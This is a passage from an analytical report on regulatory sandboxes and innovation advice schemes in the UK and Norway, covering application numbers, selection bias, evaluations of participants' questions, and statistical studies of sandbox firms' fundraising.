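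Datatilsynet attributed the fall in applications to less publicity and a more precise description of the projects it wanted. Early applicants had often asked which legal basis would allow them to use personal data, which the authority was less keen to explore in the sandbox. Agenda Kaupang thought that some applicants had misunderstood what a sandbox was. It did not see fewer applications as a problem in itself, provided the questions were sharper and more useful to others, but warned that having fewer would make it harder to represent everyone from small start-ups to large public bodies.

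Datatilsynet still learned of a widespread difficulty from those unwanted questions. So many applicants, including many it turned down, had asked about the legal basis that it produced an online course on the subject with a partner organisation, Digital Norway.

Publicity also affected demand for the UK's AI and Digital Hub, a year-long trial that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) launched in April 2024. The DRCF brings together the FCA, the ICO, the competition authority and the communications regulator Ofcom, and firms could ask the Hub questions that concerned at least two of the four. *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (DRCF, 2025) reports that the Hub received 30 applications, answered 9 in full and gave partial help to 11 more. The rest did not meet the criteria or stalled, for instance because the applicant stopped responding. Businesses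 of any size could apply, and most applicants were small or micro businesses. A marketing campaign brought a noticeable rise in applications, particularly from smaller companies.

If publicity can change the number of applicants this much, many firms that stay away may not have heard of the scheme. The models in the previous section assume that firms choose to stay silent, which would not be true of firms that didn't know about it.

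The ICO opened its sandbox for a trial phase in March 2019. It admitted 10 organisations from 65 applications, according to its *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021), although its announcement at the time put the number of applications at 64. To qualify, organisations had to use personal data in a new way, offer a clear public benefit and work in a challenging or "grey" area of the law. The ten included Heathrow Airport, the pharmaceutical company Novartis, NHS Digital and the Greater London Authority, as well as small technology companies. Later participants listed in the ICO's *Latest news* include Meta and several police forces. Even a large organisation with its own data protection lawyers may find the law unclear, so a scheme that asks for hard legal questions can attract participants that the FCA rarely sees in its sandbox.

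Since the trial, organisations have first sent the ICO an expression of interest. Staff then invite those whose projects match the ICO's current priorities to a call, and only some go on to apply formally. A count of formal applications would leave out firms that didn't get that far, so it wouldn't be directly comparable with the 2019 figure of 65.

In October 2020, an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries, according to *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a review by Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University. Applicants had to meet the criteria of every country where they wanted to operate. Nine of the 38 applicants passed the assessment, and two reached a live test.

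| Scheme | Period | Applications | Taken on | Share taken on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | 2016 to 2023 | 629 | 172 | 27% |
| FCA Innovation Pathways | to end of 2023 | 2,000 | 735 | 37% |
| Datatilsynet sandbox | 2021 to 2023 | 63 | 13 | 21% |
| ICO sandbox, trial phase | 2019 | 65 | 10 | 15% |
| AI and Digital Hub | 2024 to 2025 | 30 | 9 in full, 11 in part | 30%, or 67% with partial help |
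| Cross-border testing | from 2020 | 38 | 9 | 24% |

### How many firms could have come

These numbers are very small compared with the number of businesses that use the technologies. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covered 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 86% of businesses handled digitised data and 72% handled personal data, including data about their own employees. Of those with digitised data, 41% used AI, or about 35% of all businesses. The UK has several million businesses, so more than a million use AI. In 2025 the FCA received 194 applications to its sandbox and Innovation Pathways, of which about 60 (31%) involved AI.

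That comparison exaggerates the gap, because most AI use is of little interest to a regulator. The most common use in the survey was looking up information, often in place of a search engine. Businesses whose systems make decisions without human involvement were 5% of AI users, or just under 2% of all businesses, which is still tens of thousands.

Most applicants to the FCA's services and the AI and Digital Hub were also very small, although 82% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, against 40% of sole traders. The shortage of large firms is less serious in finance than it looks, because the FCA supervises banks and insurers directly and has other ways to learn about their systems.

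The survey also gives a rough idea of how many firms would not know they had anything to ask. Of the businesses that used AI, 46% were unaware of any regulatory guidance on it, and only 17% had a policy on its use, formal or informal. Being unaware of guidance does not make a firm's product dangerous, but a firm that has never heard of the rules would struggle to write the specific regulatory question the FCA requires and would have little reason to look for a scheme that answers one.

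### The arithmetic of a small, self-selected group

An example with invented numbers shows what can happen when few firms join a voluntary scheme. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 firms have a serious problem with their product. A regulator opens a scheme and 100 firms join, 5 of which have the problem.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Stay away | 1,995 | 7,905 | 9,900 |
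| All | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Among the 100 participants, 5% have the problem, but the true rate is 20%. The regulator sees only 5 of the 2,000 problems, or 0.25%. Even if nobody in the scheme lies and the regulator learns everything about the participants, it might still believe that the problem is a quarter as common as it is.

A simple identity links the two rates. Let H equal 1 if a firm has the problem and 0 otherwise, and let J equal 1 if it joins and 0 otherwise. Then

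rate among those who join − rate among all firms = Cov(H, J) / P(J)

P(J) is the share of firms that join. The covariance, Cov(H, J), measures whether joining and having the problem tend to go together. It is the average of H × J minus the product of the averages of H and J. H × J equals 1 only for a firm that both joins and has the problem, so its average is P(J) times the rate of the problem among firms that join. The product of the averages is P(J) times the overall rate. Dividing the covariance by P(J) therefore gives the rate among firms that join minus the overall rate.

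In the example, the average of H × J is 5 in 10,000, or 0.0005, and the product of the averages is 0.20 × 0.01, or 0.002. Subtracting the second from the first gives a covariance of −0.0015. Dividing that by 0.01, the average of J, gives −0.15, which is the 15-point gap between 5% and 20%.

A weak link between joining and having the problem can produce a large gap in a small scheme, because the share of firms that joins is in the denominator. Here the gap is 15 points, although the correlation is only about −0.04, which a researcher could easily overlook. If half of all firms joined, the same correlation would produce a gap of 1.5 points.

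The regulator's choice of participants can add to the gap. Suppose that 300 firms applied, 30 of them with the problem, and that the regulator admitted 100, including 5 with the problem. The rate falls from 20% among all firms to 10% among applicants and 5% among participants. Firms' decisions about whether to apply account for ten points of the gap, and the regulator's admission rules account for the other five. The regulator could estimate its share by looking more closely at a sample of the applicants it refused. It could not estimate the firms' share from its files, because the firms that didn't apply sent it nothing.

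The gap can also go in the other direction. A scheme that asks for difficult cases, as the ICO's does, might attract 40 firms with the problem among its 100 participants. It would then show a rate of 40%, twice the true rate, but include only 2% of all firms with the problem. If joining were unrelated to having the problem, the scheme would show the correct rate of 20% and miss 99% of those firms.

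Regulators can more easily learn what kinds of fault exist than how common they are, since a single example may be enough to prompt new guidance. If 5% of participants have a certain fault, and case officers always recognise it, a regulator with 100 participants has a more than 99% chance of finding it at least once. The chance falls to 51% with 14 participants, the number that the FCA accepted in 2025/26, and to 19% with four, a typical year for Datatilsynet. Regulators can therefore learn a good deal about common faults from these schemes, but could easily miss a rare one for several years.

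### Who is missing, according to Allen

Allen thinks that sandboxes teach regulators about a skewed sample of firms. Firms that have designed their products to comply fully with existing law don't need a sandbox, and neither do firms that claim the law does not apply to them, so regulators learn nothing about either group there. She adds that regulators do not accept every applicant and often have few established criteria for choosing. She grants that knowledge from such a sample may still be valuable, but she doubts that a sandbox is the only or the best way to get it, and suggests that much of the learning takes place in advice services.

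Her point about compliant firms fits sandboxes where the main attraction is a relaxed rule, but it fits less well where the attraction is advice. The ICO's sandbox relaxes no rules, and several participants got reassurance from it. The ICO told FutureFlow, which was building a platform to trace suspicious flows of money, that its processing of transaction data appeared unlikely to breach the law, and this helped FutureFlow find partners. A firm that complies may want to be able to tell its customers so. The FCA's refusals also suggest that some capable firms do apply, because the most common reason for refusal was that the firm did not need support, though such a firm does not necessarily obey the law. Capable firms might be absent from the sandbox partly because the FCA sends them elsewhere.

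The argument about firms that deny the law applies to them is stronger. Many firms, including moneyGPS, have come to Innovation Pathways because they were unsure whether they needed authorisation, and the FCA reports that its informal steers often deal with this question. But a firm that has already decided it needs no permission has no reason to ask, and if it applied to the sandbox anyway, it would have to show that its product fell within the FCA's remit. The application records do not show how many such firms there are.

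Allen's two missing groups would distort the picture in opposite ways. Leaving out compliant firms makes the participants look worse than the market, while leaving out firms that wrongly deny that the law applies makes them look better. The covariance in the identity could therefore be positive or negative, depending on which group is larger and how serious its problems are. The survey suggests a third group, firms that do not know there is a question, which may outnumber both of the others. Her criticism of the selection criteria applies less to the UK, where the FCA and the ICO publish theirs, though clear criteria can skew a sample as much as vague ones.

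Application records cover only firms that applied. To measure the gap between these firms and others, a regulator would also need to examine some firms that did not apply and find out how common the problem is among them.

### A duty to consult that firms rarely use

On paper, firms have no choice about consulting the ICO before a high-risk use of personal data. The duty comes from Article 36 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own law. Under the ICO's guidance, it applies only to the risk that remains after the organisation has taken measures to reduce it.

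Very few organisations reach the point of consulting. In reply to two information requests, the ICO said that it received 4, 3, 10 and 4 impact assessments in the years from 2018/19 to 2021/22, and that in 2022/23 it dealt with 4 consultations in which the organisation could not reduce a high risk. Even if every assessment led to a consultation, there were only 25 consultations in five years, in a country where 72% of businesses handle personal data. The ICO's sandbox attracted more than twice as many applications in a single round.

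Consultations may be rare because most organisations reduce their risks until they no longer need to consult, as the law encourages. Organisations that underestimate their risks, or never assess them, don't consult the regulator either, and the counts don't distinguish these cases. Applying to a sandbox, unlike requesting a consultation, does not require an organisation to admit that it has a serious risk it cannot solve.

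The number of requests for prior consultation varies widely between European countries. *The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, October 2020) reports figures from the authorities' own replies: Finland had received 90 requests, Croatia 35, Sweden 30, the UK 10, Latvia and Iceland 5 each, and Germany 1. Finland has less than a tenth of the UK's population, so differences in the use of risky technology are unlikely to explain much of this variation. The authorities may have counted different things, and some may have done more to encourage requests.

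The two Polish lawyers suspected that organisations were doing poor risk assessments and that those in Poland also feared fines. Finland had imposed 5 fines and Germany 26, which fits the idea that frequent fines discourage requests. The UK, with only 3 fines and 10 requests, fits it badly, and the lawyers accepted that they had too little data to establish a cause. They read the law as making a later penalty less likely for an organisation that consults, since it has the authority's answer before it begins. But once the authority has read a request, it can use any of its ordinary powers, so a manager with a profitable plan might prefer not to consult.

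The Polish authority had not yet given advice on any request. The first, in October 2018, lacked required information and a valid power of attorney. A few other letters were titled "request for prior consultation", but their senders wanted ordinary advice from the authority about a particular situation and had not found a high risk that they could not reduce.

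## What evaluations and interviews say about the questions firms ask

Application records show which firms came forward, but to learn whether they asked the right questions, a researcher has to talk to the firms and the officials who dealt with them. Two consultancies, an academic and the ICO itself have done this for four schemes.

The DRCF hired the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services (CSES) to assess its AI and Digital Hub. CSES held interviews, read documents and collected feedback, and the DRCF published a summary of the findings with its own conclusions in October 2025. Agenda Kaupang held 25 interviews about Datatilsynet's sandbox: 13 with outside experts and representatives of businesses and other organisations, 6 with participants, 4 with officials from the ministries that funded it, and 2 with Datatilsynet's own staff. It also had a technologist and a lawyer read the exit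 reports. ICO staff wrote both the review of their own pilot and the *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024* (2024), which covers 14 later projects.

For *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation* (2021), Lauren Fahy, a doctoral researcher at Utrecht University, used LinkedIn and the company register to list 520 UK fintech firms and invited them all to take part. Thirty-six firms answered a questionnaire and 21 senior managers gave interviews. Some firms did both, so the study covers 52 in all. Fifteen of the interviewees came from firms that were or had been in the FCA's sandbox, and six from firms that had sought a licence by the ordinary route. The European Research Council funded Fahy, and the FCA did not commission the study.

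### Applicants who did not know what to ask

CSES found that some of the Hub's applicants were too unfamiliar with the rules to know what to ask. Others had trouble explaining how their problem involved more than one regulator, as the Hub required. Both problems limited the depth of the advice.

One applicant said that without the Hub, the company would have launched in the UK not knowing which requirements existed. The firm learned of this basic risk only because it knew enough to look for help.

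The Hub's staff changed the application form several times, published a sample question with its answer, and began to contact applicants early to work out what they needed. The DRCF considers this contact essential to getting relevant questions. It also gave officials a chance to discover problems that the applicant had not mentioned. For example, if a firm asks whether its budgeting chatbot needs authorisation from the FCA, an official who asks where the chatbot gets its data may find a question for the ICO as well. But refining a question can also narrow it, so a firm that arrives with a vague worry may leave with a precise answer to only part of it.

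The Hub aimed to answer within eight weeks, but accepted applicants waited 93 to 169 days (about 13 to 24 weeks). Officials had to arrange meetings, settle the wording of questions and wait for policy that their own organisations were still developing. Every regulator involved then had to approve the answer under its own procedure, and the four differed in how much risk they would accept. A start-up running out of money may not be able to wait five months, and one that launches before it gets an answer takes the risk it was asking about.

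The FCA's sandbox rejects some of these firms. In *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a draft chapter of a doctoral thesis that draws on the same research, Fahy reports that some rejected applicants said they could not yet explain the regulatory issues their product raised and could not afford a lawyer to do it for them. Other interviewees defended the FCA's choice, since a sandbox needs firms that can discuss regulation with it. Both views are reasonable, but a scheme that insists on a well-formed question will tend to favour firms that have already had some help.

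### What officials brought up themselves

The ICO found that several organisations misunderstood the basics of data protection law, even though it had picked them for its pilot. Some did not know whether they were controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, or processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. Others were unsure which lawful basis applied or how to describe risks in an impact assessment.

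The most revealing mistake concerned anonymous data, which data protection law does not cover. Some participants thought they had made their data anonymous by encrypting or hashing it, which means replacing each value with a scrambled code. ICO staff explained that the data remains personal if the organisation keeps the key, or if someone could identify people by combining it with other records. An organisation that makes this mistake does not ask how long it may keep the data or what it must tell people, because it believes the law does not apply. The questions on an application form would not reveal the problem, so an official would have to ask how the data was stored.

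The ICO now plans for these misunderstandings at the start of each project. It also told the staff who were writing its anonymisation guidance about them. The mistakes arose among the pilot's ten carefully chosen organisations, so many others that never applied probably make them too.

Norwegian participants described something similar. Several told Agenda Kaupang that they valued Datatilsynet as a critical partner, because people who work on AI can develop blind spots and benefit from being asked why they chose one approach over another. One participant had to explain in detail, to caseworkers and the people affected, what its technology did. This was a wake-up call, and the team used what it learned to go ahead with a prototype.

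According to Fahy's draft chapter, several firms brought complicated products to the FCA's sandbox, learned from FCA staff that these would trigger burdensome rules, and then redesigned the product or changed the business model. One founder had put the product in the wrong legal category on the application form. If the mistake had not been corrected, the firm could have spent months working on a licence it did not need or could not get.

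These examples concern firms that were willing to talk. The ICO noted that the participants most candid about their difficulties appeared to gain the most from its pilot. This observation rests on the impressions of staff who worked with ten organisations, and participants with clearer problems may have had more to discuss and more to gain. It is also easier to be open about a difficulty in applying the law than to admit to a known fault in a product, and the review does not distinguish the two.

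### Where the officials' own knowledge ran out

Officials can raise an overlooked risk only if they know enough to suspect it. Agenda Kaupang found that Datatilsynet's sandbox focused on law and had limited technical expertise. Participants with strong engineers had more technical knowledge than the regulator, and those without them could not get adequate technical advice from it.

Datatilsynet's staff agreed that technology should have received more attention. They explained that a team can assume nothing is solved until the legal questions are, and so overlook a technical solution. Agenda Kaupang mention federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. A team that discusses only whether the organisations may lawfully combine their records could miss this option.

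This weakness matters most for faults in the technology itself. If a model works badly for one group of patients, a lawyer at the regulator is unlikely to find out by discussing the legal basis, so the regulator depends on the hospital's engineers to notice the fault and report it. Agenda Kaupang recommended that Datatilsynet hire more technical staff or bring outside specialists into individual projects.

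Some firms stay away because they doubt that the regulator would understand their product. Six of the 21 people Fahy interviewed said the FCA lacked expertise in their technology. One thought joining the sandbox would be a step backwards for a firm already ahead of the regulator. Others were prepared to apply anyway and teach the FCA what it needed to know. Most questionnaire respondents, however, thought the FCA had the expertise its role required. A few very advanced firms may still be missing from the sandbox because they doubt the FCA's expertise, and the FCA could learn most about new technology from those firms.

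A regulator can partly make up for what applicants leave out by choosing topics itself, but only on subjects it has thought of. Datatilsynet preferred topics such as transparency, discrimination and bias in AI systems to the questions about legal basis that many early applicants brought. A company worried about whether it may use its data at all has little reason to ask whether its model treats people fairly, so this preference probably brought out some risks that applicants would not have raised.

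### Legal questions and live tests

In the FCA's sandbox, conversation seems to matter more than testing, at least for the questions firms bring. More than half of Fahy's interviewees said they mainly wanted the test to establish that the product could fit the rules, rather than that it worked. According to the draft chapter, firms and FCA staff settled most regulatory questions before the test began, while discussing the application, the authorisation and the testing plan. The FCA rarely gave a definitive answer. It offered informal steers, and the firm worked out what compliance would involve.

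A 2019 report by a United Nations working group and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance similarly concluded, from a wider set of countries, that most regulatory questions fintech firms raise can be settled without a live test. This favours advice services, which need no customers and no testing plan. But the conclusion covers only the questions that firms thought to ask. A live test might reveal problems that nobody asked about, such as customers misreading a screen or payments failing on public holidays. A regulator that replaced its sandbox with an advice service would still answer most of the same questions, but it would lose this way of finding other problems.

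Sandbox tests are small and aren't designed to represent the market. Fahy warns that regulators may treat the results as stronger evidence than they are, particularly when writing policy for a whole sector. The FCA has referred to sandbox tests in its policy work on cryptoassets and on distributed ledgers, which are databases that many parties hold and update together. Fahy does not claim that the FCA misread the tests, but a regulator that has watched a few careful firms run successful tests could easily become too confident about other firms.

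Letting firms do so much of the interpretation is also risky. If a firm drafts the standard it will have to meet, the standard is likely to cover only the dangers the firm has recognised, unless the FCA adds others.

### Why firms apply

The reasons firms give for joining a scheme are some indication of what they will say once inside. Thirteen of the 21 firms Fahy interviewed said they would probably or almost certainly apply to the FCA's sandbox. The most common reasons were convenience and making sure they were following the law. Ten wanted to improve their reputation, three hoped for a better relationship with the FCA, and two wanted to help it make policy. None said they hoped to influence policy in their own favour.

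The questionnaire produced a different order. Sixteen of the 36 respondents wanted to reduce risks to their customers and 12 wanted to comply with the law. Only 8 mentioned reputation, 6 mentioned convenience, and 6 wanted some influence over policy. The two methods' results differ enough to suggest that the answers depend partly on how the researcher asks. People may also give the most respectable reason first, and Fahy acknowledges that few firms would admit to lobbying.

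A firm's desire for a good reputation could lead it to disclose more or less. Interviewees knew that a place in the sandbox was not an endorsement, but they said that banks, investors and customers treated it as a sign of quality. Some firms that needed no licence applied for this reason. A firm that applies to improve its reputation has a motive to present its product at its best. But a few interviewees said that business partners or investors had pushed them to apply, and some of those partners wanted the FCA to find any problems before committing money. Such a firm may lose the partner if it hides a fault that comes out later.

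According to the draft chapter, several firms had made regulators and investors nervous by promoting their ideas as novel and exciting. In the sandbox, they also learned to describe the same ideas in the language of financial regulation. This may help a case officer understand a product, but it may teach the firm which words to avoid when it later has to explain a problem.

### Fear of the regulator

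A sandbox firm shows the regulator how its product and business work, and the regulator could respond by stopping the product. Fahy found that firms were more willing to apply if they thought the FCA was open to new ideas, because they trusted it not to shut them down for being frank. Many had at first thought the FCA was closed to new ideas, but its roadshows and events, and in some cases the sandbox itself, persuaded them that it would at least consider an unusual product.

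A small group remained cynical and thought the FCA wanted to look friendly to innovation while keeping things as they were. One had heard that other firms had left the sandbox without the answers they needed. Another had become less willing to follow FCA rules in general. Four of the 21 interviewees mentioned the administrative burden as a reason to hesitate.

Trust in the sandbox team did not always extend to the rest of the FCA. Interviewees described enforcement staff as much less open to innovation, and some firms that had completed the sandbox were nervous about returning to the FCA with a new product. A good first experience may do less to make a firm frank later than its repeated dealings with the regulator would suggest, because the firm may meet a different official with a different view of risk.

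Fear of enforcement can also bring firms to a regulator, as Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting implies. Fahy's questionnaire respondents scored the FCA higher for tough enforcement than for any other quality in the study, yet the interviewees did not give this as a reason to apply. Fahy suggests that they may have taken it for granted or had other motives, but the interviews cannot show which.

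In Norway, outside experts told Agenda Kaupang that large technology firms were hard to recruit. Such firms have their own AI departments, but the experts thought that many knew too little about data protection, saw the law mainly as an obstacle and avoided projects that used personal data. One participant knew of larger businesses that were wary of any dialogue with Datatilsynet. This is second-hand evidence from one person, and it is unclear whether those businesses had something to hide or were merely cautious. But it suggests that Datatilsynet's stated intention not to take corrective measures during a project did not reassure everyone.

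### What regulators learned

The clearest results are changes to guidance. The ICO gives several examples from its later projects:

- Yoti was developing software that estimates children's ages from images. The work led the ICO to amend its explanation of when biometric data, such as measurements of a face, belongs to the "special category" that receives extra legal protection.
- FlyingBinary, which was building an online service for patients with conditions such as eating disorders, contributed to an ICO framework that helps designers to consider children's interests.
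- Zamna, a company that checks travel documents for airlines, and Smart Data Foundry, which works with financial data for research, informed draft guidance on anonymisation and on technologies that protect privacy.

Zamna's project also helped clarify who is responsible when several organisations use the same data. The airlines wanted to check that their passengers' documents were consistent, while Zamna wanted a more marketable product. The ICO concluded that organisations with different purposes can be joint controllers if those purposes complement each other and no organisation could do the processing alone. A health research programme and a group of banks had similar difficulties, and the ICO passed the common themes to colleagues reviewing its policy on joint control.

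The ICO drew on its pilot work with the identity verification company Onfido for its guidance on AI, and on its pilot work with NHS Digital for its guidance on special category data. A project with Jisc, which supports technology in British universities and colleges, showed that universities count as public authorities but do not always have the clear basis in law that other public authorities rely on. The ICO could not have learned this from a single university that had picked the wrong basis and told nobody.

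The schemes have influenced rules less than guidance, but there are some examples. The ICO worked with the Home Office on the data protection passages of official guidance on preventing serious violence. After one Norwegian project, Datatilsynet commented on a proposed regulation. Another participant realised that the law did not sufficiently support its algorithm and raised the need for new rules itself. An outside expert told Agenda Kaupang that one project had stopped because of a rule under a different ministry, and suggested that Datatilsynet send its exit reports to the responsible body.

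Staff gained knowledge and confidence. Datatilsynet's employees said that the whole authority, including those who had not worked on a project, now knew much more about AI, and that they could speak more authoritatively about systems such as ChatGPT. In January 2023 they drew on three projects to publish a report on how to inform people about the use of AI. The four regulators in the Hub became better at giving informal advice together, although the DRCF admits that the answers are not yet fully unified.

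Most of these lessons concern how the law applies to an unfamiliar arrangement, the kind of question participants brought. Fewer concern a danger to the public that the regulator had not known about, though ICO staff did find additional risks in a police data-sharing project, including the danger of matching the wrong people's records. Datatilsynet also expects its sandbox to improve its inspections, but Agenda Kaupang do not describe an inspection that went differently because of it.

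Lessons also have to reach firms outside the scheme. Several of Agenda Kaupang's outside experts thought that Datatilsynet mainly reached "the congregation", meaning people who already followed its work. Datatilsynet's sandbox newsletter grew from 115 subscribers to 591 in about a year and a half, but staff did little to measure which groups their publications reached. Some exit reports gave developers solid advice, while others were superficial or cited few decisions and little existing guidance. At the FCA, a firm whose test fails does not have to explain publicly what went wrong, so the FCA may learn from the failure while a competitor with the same idea cannot.

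### Staff who might have been inspecting

Officials who spend time in workshops have less time for complaints, inspections and ordinary guidance. An employee of another Norwegian sandbox told Agenda Kaupang that this becomes a problem when departments lend staff to a sandbox without getting full replacement and must still deliver their usual results.

Datatilsynet's position is better because the government gave it separate funding of 3 million Norwegian kroner in 2020, 9 million in 2021 and 9.2 million in 2022. This covers the staff the sandbox borrows from other departments. The total averages about 2 million kroner for each of the ten projects finished by April 2023, including the cost of starting the scheme.

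Even with separate funding, Datatilsynet's staff said, departments covered their ordinary work less well when specialists left to join a project. Many of those specialists were very experienced, and a small authority may not be able to hire someone equivalent for six months, whatever its budget. Some inspectors found it difficult to become advisers, some lawyers disliked giving advice they were not completely certain of, and some project leaders did not want to lead a second project. Agenda Kaupang recommended permanent project managers, so that specialists would need to contribute only their expertise.

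The concern about lost inspections is plausible because experienced staff are scarce, but nobody counted the inspections that Datatilsynet might otherwise have carried out. Agenda Kaupang's assignment left out cost-effectiveness and most of the internal effects, which Datatilsynet examined itself. What inspectors learn could also improve later inspections.

The UK Hub cost £1,269,248, including £256,009 for setup. In the trial year, £803,498 went on staff time and the rest on items such as marketing and the evaluation. The Hub helped 20 applicants, at a total cost of about £63,000 each. The DRCF does not estimate what its policy and legal specialists would otherwise have done with their time. Because they came from four regulators, the loss to any one of them was probably modest. Still, £63,000 is a high price for an informal, non-binding answer, and the published case studies and the experience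 of working together would have to be worth a good deal to justify it.

### Questions that the evaluators did not ask

Regulators commissioned or wrote all of these studies except Fahy's. CSES and Agenda Kaupang still reported delays and other weaknesses, but the regulators set the assignments. Datatilsynet wanted to know whether it had met its goals, reached its audiences and provided professional benefits. Agenda Kaupang's interview guide included questions about how participants had heard of the sandbox, whether the application criteria were clear, and what kind of help they would have liked more of. It had no question about whether they had avoided any subject. The outside experts were asked which issues deserved a larger place among the projects, which comes closest to asking about missing risks.

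Most respondents were satisfied. The 14 participants in the ICO's later projects rated its sandbox team an average of 9.1 out of 10 for the application stage, and 13 of them rated it an average of 9.7 for the planning stage. Eight answered a later survey, and all of them agreed that they understood better what the law required. Some estimated that they had saved tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. However, a firm could give these answers sincerely without having told the regulator about a serious fault.

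Agenda Kaupang spoke to one person from an organisation that could have joined Datatilsynet's sandbox but did not. Fahy did more to find such firms, but former sandbox participants were still over-represented, and large, established companies were under-represented. Managers who distrust the regulator may also be less willing to discuss it with a stranger. Fahy's study is therefore better evidence that fear exists than of how many firms it keeps away.

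Allen concludes that the available evidence suggests benefits for participating firms but doesn't show how sandboxes affect regulation more broadly. The changes to the ICO's guidance are an effect on regulation, so her conclusion is a little too strong for the data protection schemes. It holds for the risks that firms leave out, because none of the evaluators tried to measure them. Independent engineers could do so by examining a few products after the projects ended, without seeing the exit reports. The regulator could then compare the faults they found with the risks that the firm had raised and those that the regulator's staff had added.

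## What statistical studies of sandbox firms measure

So far, economists have compared firms that entered the FCA's sandbox with firms that stayed outside it, mainly to measure how much money the firms later raised. In principle, the same method could show whether the participants' products went on to cause less harm.

Simple success rates are weak evidence of a sandbox's effect. In 2017 the FCA reported that 75% of firms in the first group had completed testing and that about 90% of those were heading for a wider launch, but it gave no figures for similar firms outside the sandbox. eMarketer's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* compares the 22% of sandbox firms that had closed with the 60% of new UK businesses that fail within three years. But the 60% covers new businesses of every kind, and the FCA had hand-picked the sandbox firms, some of which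 had not yet had three years to fail.

### Separating the scheme from the firms that enter it

In an invented example, sandbox firms raise money in 10% of quarters before they enter the sandbox and 15% afterwards, while similar firms outside it go from 6% to 8% over the same period.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms | 10% | 15% | +5 points |
| Similar outsiders | 6% | 8% | +2 points |
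| Gap | 4 points | 7 points | +3 points |

Sandbox firms led outsiders by seven points in the later period, but the sandbox can't be credited with all seven because four existed before anyone entered. It also can't be credited with all five points that sandbox firms gained, because outsiders gained two. Subtracting the earlier lead from the later one leaves three points, as does subtracting the outsiders' gain from the sandbox firms' gain. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the sandbox. A founder with a promising new product might apply to the sandbox and approach investors in the same month, and the estimate would then attribute the product's effect to the sandbox.

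Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing participants with firms that entered the sandbox later. The FCA chose both groups, so they should share whatever qualities got them admitted.

### More money after entry

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, used both kinds of comparison. Most of the team worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They took the five groups that entered the sandbox between November 2016 and April 2019 and looked up their fundraising in PitchBook, a database of investment deals. Removing large companies such as Lloyds and HSBC, and firms with incomplete records, left 56 sandbox firms. They first compared firms that had entered with firms that had yet to enter. Then they matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 fintechs that never entered but were similar in age, location, industry and business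 status and had a chief executive of the same gender.

Both methods gave an increase of about 15% in capital raised, or some $700,000 at the average deal size. The often-quoted 50% comes from the chance of raising any money in a given quarter, which rose by 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1%. *When regulation enables innovation*, from the Global City, which promotes the UK as a financial centre, calls the gains a "structural advantage". Even after the increase, a typical participant raised nothing in nine quarters out of ten.

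The 15% figure is less reliable than the 50%. Most quarters contain no deal, and zero has no logarithm, so the team analysed the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With so many zeros, the estimate depends on the unit of money used. If entry makes a deal 3.1 percentage points more likely, switching from thousands of dollars to single dollars adds about 0.031 × ln(1,000), or 0.21, to the estimate, although the deals are the same. The team also tried models designed for data with many zeros and again found a positive effect, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

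Firms about to enter showed no sign of already raising more money than those that would enter later, which counts against the idea that they applied just as they were starting to grow quickly. The journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

### Stronger firms from the start

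Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five groups but separated two questions. They asked whether sandbox firms did better than similar outsiders (which they called screening) and whether sandbox firms did better after entry than before (momentum). They matched each sandbox firm with a high-growth start-up in the same industry founded in the same year. The averages below cover 46 pairs for company size and 38 pairs for fundraising.

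| | Outsiders | Sandbox firms | Sandbox firms before entry | Sandbox firms after entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which they raised capital | 12.8% | 17.4% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Employees | 10.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| Liabilities | £0.9m | £3.2m | £3.0m | £3.5m |
| Assets | £4.4m | £2.9m | £2.2m | £3.6m |

Sandbox firms had more employees and more debt than outside firms, and they raised money more often. Their assets did not differ significantly, and none of the four measures changed significantly after firms entered the sandbox. Hellmann and colleagues concluded that which firms the sandbox admitted mattered more than any boost it gave them.

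The researchers did find benefits for other firms. When a company entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of the industry's firms outside the sandbox raised money after four quarters. The researchers tested several quarters for each outcome, so some of these results may be due to chance, although the two-quarter result is strong. They suggest that competitors copy what the FCA has accepted. For example, the UK's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. But a firm that copies an approved safeguard also copies its gaps, including any risk that the first firm and the FCA both missed.

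### How both results can hold

The two teams agree that sandbox firms do better than outsiders but disagree about whether entry itself adds anything, perhaps partly because the samples are small. Hellmann and colleagues estimate that a firm's chance of raising capital in a quarter fell by 1.4 percentage points after entry. Their statistics imply a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 8 points to a rise of nearly 6. The 3.1-point rise found by Cornelli and colleagues is well within that range. A 50% rise would be outside it, because the firms in Hellmann's sample raised money much more often to begin with, and half of their 19.6% rate is almost 10 points.

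The models also differ. Cornelli and colleagues allowed the effect of entry to vary with the firm's age, the chief executive's gender and whether the firm was in London. Unless they first adjusted these variables, their main estimate describes a firm that scores zero on all three, which would be a brand-new firm outside London with a female chief executive. They also found that firms under five years old gained most, so the effect may be real for very young firms and too small to detect in a broader sample.

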